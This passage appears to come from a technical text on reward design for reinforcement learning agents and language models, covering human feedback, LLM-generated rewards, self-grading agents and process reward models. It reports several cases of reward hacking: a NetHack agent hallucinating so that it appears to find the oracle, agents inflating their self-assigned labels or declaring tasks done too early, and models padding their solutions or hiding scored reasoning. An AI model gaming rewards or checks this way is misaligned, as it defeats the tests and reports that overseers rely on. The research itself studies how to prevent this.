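Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, offer an explanation for such circuits other than careless teaching. A teacher who says "good dog" may expect the dog to conclude that it did the right thing, not to look for ways to hear "good dog" more often. A circuit does no harm to a learner that interprets praise this way.

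Participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers then checked whether a dog could gain reward by going in circles. One six-step loop went along the path, back through the garden and round to the start, and earned 1.20 on average. With a γ of 0.99, the feedback from 38 of the 39 people would have led a reward-maximising dog into a loop.

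The participants had enough information to see the problem. When asked, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Changing the scale made little difference. In a further experiment, 36 of 40 people created a circuit when the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments, and 35 of 40 did when it offered only words.

To test whether teachers remove the circuits as the learner improves, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, had 37 people train one dog over eight simulated days. The researchers programmed the dog's improvement in advance, and on the last day it walked the six-step loop. The loop still earned 0.67 on average, with a positive total from 24 of the 37 participants. In a longer version with seven days of perfect behaviour, the loop's average fell to 0.19, which was not reliably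 different from zero, but people still praised the individual correct steps, giving about 0.43 on average.

The dogs in these experiments were not learning, so participants never saw one exploit their praise. Ho and colleagues report the same strong bias towards communication in a third set of experiments, in which people taught real learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward. Together with Knox and Stone's results, this is good evidence that designers should adapt the learner to the way people teach rather than expect teachers to design incentives.

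### Two repairs and their limits

One fix is to ignore future praise by setting the discount factor γ to 0, as TAMER does. In the corridor, the agent then compares +1 for a step forward with −0.5 for a step back and walks to the goal. But it learns only which steps earn praise, not the goal they lead to. If something blocks the usual path, a teacher has to train it again, whereas an agent that knew the goal could plan a way around.

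The other fix is to treat praise as an advantage, as COACH does. The agent then makes a step forward more likely and a step back less likely, and it never adds up the praise for a round trip. This method also copes better with a generous teacher. Adding the same amount of praise to every action in a state doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all the actions can't rise at once.

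Neither repair works with every teacher. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 16 of the 39 participants praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. If the teacher praises steps in both directions equally, TAMER learns no preference between them, and COACH's updates cancel on average. The program would have to infer that the teacher was giving a general rule, such as "stay on the path", and that the dog also had a destination.

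Knox and Stone's follow-up article, *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, found that positive feedback still caused problems in continuous tasks, where the agent should have no reason to avoid the goal because no final state ends the praise. The problems arose when the agent updated its estimates for nearby states more often than for distant ones, as agents in large environments usually have to do.

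### Comparing short clips

A teacher who responds to individual actions has to watch the agent continuously, which is impractical when training takes millions of steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that needs much less human feedback. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The program uses these choices to train a network that gives a reward r̂ for every step.

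If the predicted rewards in the first clip add up to R₁ and those in the second to R₂, the model assumes that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, for example, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on the predicted rewards, and the agent's behavior provides new clips to compare. The researchers trained several reward networks and chose the pairs of clips for which the networks' predictions differed most.

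People compared clips covering less than 1% of the agent's experience. On simulated robot tasks, agents trained with about 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons learned substantially on most of the games but often scored below agents trained on the game score. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

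People had to keep making comparisons during training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward network learned only about the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent, and its predictions became unreliable as the agent improved. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. New comparisons let people mark such behaviour down once it appears.

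Because the agent adds up the predicted rewards, it can also find positive circuits, loops that earn reward each time it repeats them. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the overall level of the rewards. Suppose the network gives +1 for a step towards the goal and −1 for a step away. Adding 0.5 to every step leaves all the comparisons unchanged, but a step towards the goal and back now earns 1 instead of 0. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero, which sets the overall level but doesn't guarantee that no loop earns a positive total.

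### When the teacher leaves

An agent that treats praise as reward can lose what it has learned when the teacher stops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, showed this with a simulated caregiver. The agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid with three obstacles, and the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. Each move forward carries a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 attempts the caregiver leaves, but the agent keeps learning. Since moving now brings only penalties, it soon stops going to the green square.

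The remedy is to train a second network to predict the caregiver's rewards while the caregiver is present, then use its predictions as an intrinsic reward after the caregiver leaves. With this reward, the agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed. The method also worked when the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping another player by moving a boulder out of its way. The agent kept helping in new grids after the caregiver left.

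Switching off learning would also have preserved the behaviour, so the more interesting test is whether the internal reward can teach the agent something new. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. Agents that kept learning from the internal reward did better than agents whose networks no longer changed, and about as well as agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards. Predicting the reward for one step is easier than choosing a whole sequence of actions, which may be why the reward network adapted to the new grids more readily than the policy did.

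But the internal reward has to be accurate. When the researchers trained the reward network on a twelfth of the data, the agent earned more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the green square less often, because it had found loops that the inaccurate network rewarded. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem on a larger scale in Pong, but here no teacher was left to correct it. In these grids, each doubling of caregiver rewards cut the network's prediction error roughly tenfold, so extra time with the caregiver helped a lot.

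Human praise would probably be harder to internalise. The simulated caregiver rewarded only final results, while a real one might praise the agent for picking up the boulder. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that an agent that couldn't infer the caregiver's purpose would then learn to value moving boulders for its own sake.

### Correcting a robot's actions

A teacher who can control the robot can show it the right action directly. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot arm practise and takes over briefly when it gets into difficulty. The training system stores these corrections along with the robot's own attempts. The reward is still sparse and comes from a classifier that detects success from camera images.

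The robots learned tasks such as inserting computer memory and assembling furniture in one to two and a half hours of practice, with success rates close to 100%. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. Corrections give more information than praise or criticism because they show the robot what to do. They also can't create a positive circuit, since they add nothing to the reward. But the person has to be able to perform the difficult part of the task, whereas a teacher using TAMER only has to recognise when the agent has done it well.

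## Letting a language model supply the internal reward

People know that a key may open a door, but they can't watch the billions of steps an agent may need to learn a hard game. A language model can supply some of the same knowledge at much lower cost.

A novelty bonus depends only on how often the agent has met something, so in the key-and-door room the agent earns the same bonus for first seeing the key as for first seeing a crack in the wall. The bonus doesn't account for the key's use in opening the door. Language models learn from text in which people use keys to open doors, so a model can rate picking up the key as progress before the agent has ever opened the door.

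Researchers have turned a language model's knowledge into rewards in three ways. The model can compare events, propose goals for the agent, or write a program that computes the reward. The agent can still be a small, fast network, and the language model doesn't need to be able to control the agent.

### Comparing events

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare events from NetHack, a dungeon game with a different layout every time. The game displays a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", on 10% to 20% of screens, and they used these messages as captions.

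They first collected about 10 million screens from agents at different stages of training on the game score. From these they drew 500,000 pairs and gave the captions to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. They prompted it to summarise what it knew about NetHack, analyse the two captions, and choose the first, the second or neither. In one example, Llama 2 chose a caption about a staircase and a helmet over "It's solid stone." It explained that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, although the caption described a staircase going up.

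The researchers then trained a small network to give each message a score r. They fitted the scores to Llama 2's choices, just as Christiano and colleagues had fitted rewards to people's choices between video clips. An answer of "neither" counts as half a vote for each message. The trained network supplies the reward without any further calls to Llama 2.

In the last phase, an agent plays the game and learns by PPO from the internal reward, with or without the game's own reward. Messages that score below the median earn nothing. Any other message earns

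r / N³

where N is the number of times it has appeared in the current game. The second appearance therefore earns an eighth as much as the first, and even endless repetition adds only 20% to the first reward. If the 0.5 for picking up the key shrank in this way, picking it up and dropping it until time ran out would return 0.55 instead of 13.85. Going straight to the door would still return 1.28, although the agent could gain slightly from one or two extra pick-ups first. When Klissarov and colleagues left out the division, their agents got stuck in loops, trying to use armour and weapons that the available actions didn't let them use.

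### Results against the game score

An agent trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards raised the score further, sometimes to twice that of the agents that had supplied the screens.

The agent trained on the score hurried down the dungeon and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The Motif agent stayed alive longer and killed more monsters. It killed its own pet in 33% of games, while the agent trained on the score did so in 99%. Killing the pet earns points and stops the pet from taking later kills, but few human players would do it.

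Klissarov and colleagues think that Motif works partly because it rewards events that tend to lead to something good. An agent that opens a door gets a reward before it has found anything on the other side, which makes credit assignment easier. In this respect the reward resembles a value function. But Motif adds the score of each event, whereas potential-based shaping adds the change in a score, so the best policy is not guaranteed to stay the same.

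Random network distillation, the novelty bonus that had done well on Montezuma's Revenge, did not significantly improve the NetHack score. A version of Motif that gave every message the same value was not competitive either, so the gains depended on Llama 2's choices and not just on attention to the messages. In tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents without Motif never succeeded, even with the novelty bonus. Motif agents made substantial progress, even when trained on the internal reward alone.

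However, the score contributed to the win over the score-trained agent. The screens came from agents trained on the score for up to a billion steps. The usual prompt also told Llama 2 to prefer agents that raised their score by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. A prompt without these hints also worked well, but the results were clearly better with them.

Designers can also change the agent's behaviour through the prompt. An agent trained with a prompt that favoured gold collected 106% more gold than one trained with the prompt without hints, and a prompt that favoured combat led to 150% more kills. The combat prompt also made the reward network favour attacking the pet.

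### Hallucinating the oracle

In the hardest task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With Motif's reward and the task reward combined, the agent found the oracle in about 30% of games.

When Klissarov and colleagues looked at how the agent succeeded at finding the oracle, they found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed the mould and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent would approach a monster and avoid attacking it, even if the monster attacked first, until the monster looked like the oracle. The check for success used only what appeared on the screen, so the task counted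 as complete.

An agent trained on the task reward alone didn't find this trick. The other agent learned to survive and fight from Motif's reward, and those skills let it exploit the faulty check. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone can produce gaming when added together.

The fault still lay in the outcome reward, which was 50 whether the oracle was real or hallucinated. A better internal reward might have kept the agent from finding the trick, but the trick would still have worked. The more direct fix was to reject any success that occurred while the agent was hallucinating. With that check, Motif agents still found the oracle, though less often.

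The wording of the prompt also affected the agent's behavior. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning led the agent to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. On the ordinary score task, the same rewording made no significant difference. A designer who tests a prompt only on an easy task could therefore miss its effect on a harder one.

### Labelling events during training

Motif needs a varied collection of screens before training starts. Collecting one usually requires an agent that can already make progress, and a designer with a sparse reward doesn't have one. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2025) removed the need for an advance collection with ONI, a system in which the language model labels captions from the agent's own games while the agent is learning.

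The agent plays about 30,000 steps a second, far more than a language model can process. ONI therefore runs the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on a separate machine, and the agent never waits for it. New captions go to the front of the queue. In a run of 2 billion steps, which takes 19 to 20 hours, the model labels about 810,000 captions, or about one for every 2,500 steps.

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of building a reward from the labels.

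| Method | Question for the language model | Reward for an unlabelled caption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Is this caption helpful? | 0 | Slightly below classification |
| Classification | Is this caption helpful? | 1 if a trained network predicts "helpful", otherwise 0 | Matched Motif on every task except the oracle |
| Ranking | Which of two captions is better? | A score from a trained network | No significant gain over classification |

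On the three sparse tasks (the third level, the fourth level and the oracle), agents trained on the task reward alone failed completely, and all the ONI agents did far better. They did so without the extra billion steps that Motif needs to collect its screens. The oracle results deserve less weight because agents could game that task, and Zheng and colleagues knew this but kept it in its original form.

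Retrieval does little more than store a yes-or-no label for each caption. It probably did so well because the early levels of NetHack keep producing the same few messages, such as "You find a hidden passage." With only 1% of the labels, retrieval's performance on the oracle task fell sharply, while classification, which uses a trained network, did about as well as before. Ranking can distinguish a few gold pieces from hundreds, which yes-or-no labels can't, but that may matter only later in the game.

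Running the language model on four graphics processors instead of one produced many more labels but no significant improvement. When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1, the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters did about equally well on the score and oracle tasks. Klissarov and colleagues had found that larger versions of Llama 2 gave higher success rates, so the newer small model probably already contained enough knowledge about the early game.

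### Proposing goals

AMIGo, which Campero and colleagues introduced in 2021, set goals for an agent before language models were used for this. A teacher network picks a goal, such as a square in a grid, and the agent gets an internal reward for reaching it. The teacher gets a reward if the agent takes at least a threshold number of steps to reach the goal, and a penalty if the agent gets there sooner or fails. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so the teacher has to find harder goals.

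With a threshold of five steps in the key-and-door room, the teacher would be penalized for choosing a square three steps away and rewarded for choosing the key, if the agent reached it. But it would get the same reward for choosing an empty corner as far away as the key. AMIGo's teacher therefore learns which goals are difficult for the agent, but has no information about which are useful.

ELLM (Du et al., 2023) gets its goals from a language model, which can suggest picking up a key because a locked door is nearby. ELLM turns the goal and a caption of the latest event into lists of numbers and measures the cosine of the angle between them. The closer the cosine is to 1, the more similar the two texts and the larger the reward, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate test for each goal.

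ELLM must call a language model for every observation, which is too slow for 2 billion steps of NetHack. Zheng and colleagues tested a faster version that represents a text by its words, ignoring their order, and reduces the reward for repeated events. It did nearly as well as Motif and ONI on the standard tasks. This suggests that rewards for the early game don't require much understanding, as long as they pick out roughly the right events.

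The version that needs less compute failed when the goal was more complicated. Zheng and colleagues tested it on two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters, and killing monsters without collecting gold. The two agents behaved almost identically, which is unsurprising because the goals use mostly the same words. Retrieval with Llama 3.1's labels produced one agent that concentrated on gold and another that concentrated on fighting.

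### Writing reward code

In Eureka (Ma et al., 2023), the language model receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, then writes a program that computes a reward from quantities such as a robot's position and speed. Agents train on that reward, and the language model revises the program based on a summary of how the training went. The cycle then repeats.

Suppose the language model's first reward function for the key-and-door room adds 0.5 on every step the agent holds the key. An agent that picks up the key and stands still until time runs out gets a discounted return of 27.4, while one that goes on to open the door gets 5.2. A summary of the training run would show that the agent nearly always held the key and never opened the door. The language model could then replace this per-step reward with a one-time reward for picking up the key.

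This loop resembles the search by Singh and colleagues, who judged each candidate reward function by the designer's true objective. A language model can start from informed guesses and so may need far fewer candidates, but each one still requires a training run. If no agent ever succeeds, all the candidates have the same success rate, so the summary has to include other measurements, such as how often the agent picked up the key.

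A reward written as code takes little compute to run. An engineer can read it before training starts and test it on recorded attempts to see whether a failure would ever earn more than a success. Zheng and colleagues point out that this approach requires the environment's source code or a detailed description of its variables, and that the code can't easily process images or text. For example, an engineer would find it hard to write a short program that recognises which of NetHack's messages are good news.

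More recently, researchers have had robot rewards designed by agents that rewrite their own code, including the code that governs how they rewrite it.

### Agents that grade themselves

If the agent is itself a language model, it can judge its own progress. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, built such an agent, called Self-Guide. Before each action, the model writes a brief assessment of the attempt so far and labels the latest step positive, neutral or negative. The assessment stays in view while the model chooses its next action. During training, the labels also become rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The total for an attempt is

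outcome reward + λ × (sum of the label rewards)

and GRPO compares these totals within each group of attempts.

The weight λ is zero for the first 40 of 100 training steps, so the assessments guide the agent's actions but add nothing to its reward. The weight then rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70, and returns to zero by step 80.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on text simulations of household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. The table shows success rates averaged over the three benchmarks.

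| Model | Outcome reward only | With assessments | With assessments and label rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1% | 59.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.6% | 77.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1% | 80.4% | 83.7% |

Across the three models, about two-thirds of the improvement came from having the model write the assessments, even without using them as rewards. Using the labels as rewards added about four percentage points on average, which is useful but much smaller than the gain a comparison with plain GRPO suggests.

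The timing of the rewards mattered more than their presence. With the smallest model on the shopping task, the agent succeeded 49.2% of the time with assessments alone and 56.3% with the full schedule. The success rate fell to 39.7% when the label rewards were on from the start, and to 53.2% when they stayed on until the end.

### Why self-grading drifts

Each positive label adds 0.1 to the agent's total, whether or not the step was good. While λ is 1, the agent therefore earns the most by labelling every step positive. An attempt at a household task can last 50 steps, so an agent that labelled all 50 positive without finishing the task would earn 5. An agent that finished in ten steps, all labelled positive, would earn 2, including 1 for the outcome.

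GRPO makes it easy for training to move in this direction because it magnifies small differences between failed attempts, as it does with novelty bonuses. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail and have the same labels, except that one attempt has a positive label where the others have a neutral one. Training then makes every token in that attempt more likely, including the word "positive", even if its actions were no better than those in the other seven.

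Self-Guide's schedule limits how long this can happen. The model first learns to write assessments that help it act, and the label rewards are at full strength for only about 20 training steps. Wang and colleagues reduce these rewards at the end because they are not potential-based and could otherwise pull the final policy away from the task. The rising success rates suggest that little drift occurred in that time, but they don't show that the labels would stay accurate in a much longer run. The schedule also cannot correct a wrong label.

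A separate grader would prevent the agent from inflating its own scores, but it might judge that agent's attempts poorly. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter grader to imitate the assessments of a 32-billion-parameter model. When they used the grader's assessments as rewards in their method, training became unstable. They attribute this to the grader having learned from a fixed set of attempts that no longer resembled the agent's.

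Another way to control drift is to judge the grader by later results. JD-P (2024) built weave-agent, an experimental agent that wrote its actions as Python programs. In each cycle, the agent also had to state what it expected to happen and write at least one program to check the result. These checks could include yes-or-no questions to the language model, with the probability of "yes" as the score. According to comments in the code, earlier versions often tried to declare a task finished too soon, so JD-P required the agent to pass tests before marking a task complete.

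The agent also used such checks to reward itself for intermediate tasks. Without an outside constraint, it would earn the most reward by writing a check that always passes. To prevent this, the developer credited each reward program according to the verified successes that came after it.

Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts and 35 end in a verified success. One reward program passes 40 of the attempts, and 30 of those succeed. That 75% success rate is well above the overall 35%, so the program deserves credit. Another program passes all 100 attempts. The success rate among the attempts it passes is still 35%, so a program that rewards every attempt earns no credit.

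This method needs some verified successes, because if all 100 attempts failed, neither program would have any success to predict. It also needs a sound final check. In the oracle task, a reward program that detected hallucination would have predicted "success" very well and earned a lot of credit. JD-P's account describes a developer's experience with one agent, not a controlled comparison, so it is better evidence that self-written checks tend to become lenient than that this remedy works.

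## Scoring the steps of reasoning models and language agents

An agent that grades its own steps can raise its reward by grading generously. Most developers of language models therefore grade the steps with a separately trained process reward model or a calculation based on the agent's results. Researchers first built process reward models for mathematics, where a written solution divides naturally into lines, and later adapted them for agents that search the web or repair software.

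What the score measures matters as much as its source. It can measure whether a step is correct or whether the step made success more likely. The two often agree, but they give a model trained on them very different incentives.

### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared step labels with final-answer labels on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps and needed much less labelling. But a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and feedback on steps helped to reduce this. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a reasoning error fell from 14.0% in the best earlier system to 3.4%.

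Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved on to competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human labels, which marked the steps of 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They trained a process reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and scored each solution by the product of these probabilities.

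The researchers then had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and had the scorer choose one per problem. The chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. This is strong evidence that step labels help in choosing between finished solutions. It is weaker evidence that they help in training, because a model that trains on the scores can adapt to the scorer's mistakes, unlike a fixed pool of solutions.

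### Labels from finishing the solution

Human labels are expensive, and labelling mathematics at this level takes skill. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) generated the labels automatically. A language model finishes the solution several times from each step, and a program checks the final answers. If four of eight continuations reach the correct answer, the step scores 0.5. In another version, the step scores 1 if any continuation is correct and 0 otherwise. A process reward model trained on these labels can then score new steps without further continuations.

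Reinforcement learning with the resulting scores raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, the harder set.

The labels measure whether the model can still reach the answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. A faulty step gets a good score if the model notices the error and repairs it. A sound but difficult step gets a poor score if the model can't continue from it.

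These estimates are also noisy. When the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard deviation of 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25. Most single steps change the chance of success by less than that. Scoring a ten-step solution this way takes 80 continuations, and halving the error would take 320. Training a scorer on many solutions averages out some of the noise, which is one reason not to use the raw estimates.

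### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Suppose a model has a 0.2 chance of solving a problem before it writes anything. After its first step the chance is 0.5, after the second it is 0.4, and the third step gives the right answer, which makes it 1.0. If the reward for each step is the change in the chance of success, the three steps earn

+0.3, −0.1 and +0.6

The total is 0.8, the last estimate minus the first. If the model restates the problem twice after its first step, the estimate stays at 0.5 and those two steps earn nothing. If it writes a bad step and then undoes it, it loses 0.2 and then gains 0.2. Padding the solution therefore doesn't change the total.

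The intermediate values cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential and no discounting. Here, however, the last value is the outcome instead of being fixed at zero, and it has to come from the answer checker. If a learned scorer supplied it, a wrong but convincing answer rated at 1.0 would also earn a total of 0.8. A checker would set the last value to 0, making the total −0.2.

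The trainer also has to apply each reward to its own step. If GRPO received only the totals, the step rewards would cancel out, as in potential-based shaping, and only the outcome would remain.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) rewarded each step by how much it changed the chance that a separate policy, the prover, would finish the solution correctly. If the policy being trained served as its own prover, the step rewards would, on average, push training in the same direction as the outcome reward. A different prover can add information if it is neither too weak nor too strong. For example, if a prover solves the problem 95% of the time from any starting point, its success rate can't show whether a step was good or bad.

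The researchers trained scorers to predict this change and reported accuracy more than 6% higher than with outcome-trained reward models, and five to six times the sample efficiency. Prakash and Buvanesh's failures on hard graphs show that researchers can also choose the wrong prover.

### Scores implied by outcome training

The trainer can also obtain step scores from a reward model that has seen only final results. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), uses two copies of a language model. One stays fixed as the reference, and the other learns from right and wrong answers. The score of token y in a given context is

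β log(p(y) / p₀(y))

where p is the probability from the trained copy, p₀ is the probability from the reference, and β sets the scale. The trainer adds up the scores over a whole answer and adjusts the trained copy so that the sum is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. Tokens that are typical of correct answers end up with positive scores, although nobody has labelled any of them.

Yuan, Li and colleagues had derived this score in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). They showed that in a perfectly fitted model, the running total of the scores estimates the value of the partial answer, so each token's score is a change in value. With finite data the fit is imperfect, and a phrase may get a positive score only because it happened to appear in correct answers.

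PRIME updates the scorer throughout training, using the policy's latest answers and their results. A scorer trained only on old attempts becomes less accurate as the policy changes, and the updates reduce this problem. Compared with training on the outcome alone, PRIME reached the same reward in about 40% of the steps, and its final reward was 6.9% higher.

### When longer solutions earn more

Step rewards can encourage a model to pad its solutions even when every score is accurate, depending on how the trainer combines the scores. Suppose a scorer rates the correctness of each step and gives every step of a sound solution 0.9. If the trainer adds up the scores, a three-step solution gets 2.7, while a ten-step solution to the same problem gets 9, even if seven of its steps only repeat something true.

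Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that their models learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps. Some reward models that were good at choosing between finished solutions gave worse training results than rewarding the outcome alone.

Other ways of combining the scores change the incentive. The table shows the results for the three-step solution, the ten-step solution, and two solutions with one bad step each, scored 0.1.

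| Method | Three steps at 0.9 | Ten steps at 0.9 | One bad step in three | One bad step in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Averaging the step scores removes the reward for padding a sound solution, but the model can still offset a mistake by adding easy steps. Multiplying the scores penalises length, even when a problem needs a long solution. Padding does not change the minimum score in any of the four cases.

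Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built their method PURE on the minimum, in *Stop Summation*. A reinforcement learning program normally adds up rewards, so they changed the rewards to make the sum come out close to the minimum. Each step with score rᵢ receives

rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σ e^(−rⱼ/T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all steps, and a small temperature T gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score. With T at 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 become rewards of about 0.0003, 0.0999 and 0.0003. Three steps at 0.9 receive 0.3 each and ten receive 0.09 each, so both solutions total 0.9.

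In experiments with three base models, training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. Training with the minimum matched the accuracy of training on checked answers in about 30% of the training steps. The best model was also trained with checked answers on a tenth of the problems, and it averaged 53.3% across five mathematics benchmarks.

A model can still game a reward based on the minimum step score. If it writes only "Let us consider the problem carefully," it has made no mistake, and that one step might score 0.95, more than a full solution. Cheng and colleagues found models that produced very short outputs or discussed a problem without solving it. Checking the answers helps because an empty solution fails the check even if its steps contain no mistakes.

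### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

DeepSeek tried a process reward model while developing R1 and abandoned it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it uses computing power and complicates the system. DeepSeek did find such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

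PRIME avoids the first problem by scoring tokens, so nobody has to decide where a step begins. For agents that use tools, each tool call is a natural boundary. Continuations and outcome-trained scores make up for the lack of human labels, but they add noise and computation. For the third problem, PURE removes the incentive to pad, and PRIME keeps the scorer up to date using results the trainer already has.

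These replies show that DeepSeek's difficulties can be avoided, but they don't show that step scores would have helped R1. PRIME and PURE were tested on models with at most about 7 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth the size of R1. DeepSeek published no figures for its failed attempt and wrote that the failure did not rule the approach out. R1 also had less to gain from step scores than a weaker model or an agent with a longer task, because it could solve many of its training problems from the start.

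When its written reasoning is scored, a model may also learn to leave out whatever lowers its score and still act on it. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its graders do not see its models' reasoning.

### TRACE: does each tool call make the answer easier to predict?

A search agent may make dozens of tool calls before it answers. Even in a failed attempt, its early searches may have found the right documents. Having a model finish the task many times from every call would require many more tool calls, because each continuation makes its own.

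Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, replaced the continuations with a measurement that takes much less compute. They stop the transcript after each tool result and measure the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the known correct answer as the next piece of text. If the answer is a person's name and the agent has just opened a page that mentions it, that probability rises sharply. The frozen model generates no text, and the agent is never shown the correct answer.

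Let ℓₖ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after k tool calls. It is zero if the model is certain of the answer and negative otherwise. The remaining gap is

dₖ = −ℓₖ + 0.1

and the credit for the next call is

δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

A call that halves the gap earns log 2, or 0.69, whatever the size of the gap. A call that leaves the gap unchanged earns zero, and one that widens it earns a negative reward. If successive gaps are 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0.5, the three calls earn 0.69, 0 and 1.61. The total is 2.30, or log(5/0.5), which again depends only on the first and last gaps.

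The logarithm makes a change near the answer count for more than an equal change far from it. Tao and colleagues compare two calls that both raise the average log-probability by about 3.55, one from −5.12 to −1.57 and the other from −10.66 to −7.11. With an offset smaller than 0.1, the first earns 1.18 and the second 0.41, because the second still leaves the agent far from the answer.

#### Sharing credit with earlier calls

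A search often returns only a list of links, and the gap closes when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and the credits of the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In the example above, the three calls now get 0.71, 0.72 and 1.61.

This helps the search that found the right link, but it also weakens the protection against padding. The second call changed nothing, but it now earns 0.72 because a useful call followed it. If the agent makes another useless call before the first one, the added call earns 0.23 and the total rises from 3.03 to 3.26. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that exact cancellation holds only for the one-step credits.

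Most of the signal still comes from the outcome. The advantage of each token in a tool call is the usual GRPO advantage plus 0.2 times the credit for that call. The last three calls also receive an extra share of the outcome advantage. When every attempt at a question fails, the calls that brought the agent closer to the answer still get positive credit, so the model can learn from groups that provide no signal under ordinary GRPO.

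#### Results

Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, to answer synthetic questions that require facts from at least two documents. The models could search a fixed collection of documents, open one and find text in it. The researchers then tested them on BrowseComp-Plus, which also uses a fixed collection, and on three benchmarks that use the live web.

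| Model and training | BrowseComp-Plus | BrowseComp | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 7.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| 4B, GRPO | 30.0 | 5.1 | 38.8 | 44.0 |
| 4B, TRACE | 35.6 | 6.7 | 44.6 | 49.0 |
| 30B, untrained | 8.4 | 4.4 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| 30B, GRPO | 36.4 | 10.8 | 45.6 | 37.0 |
| 30B, TRACE | 42.6 | 12.9 | 52.0 | 45.0 |

TRACE beat GRPO in all eight comparisons. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, the outcome reward alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement over the untrained model. The step credits added 5.6 points for the smaller model and 6.2 for the larger one.

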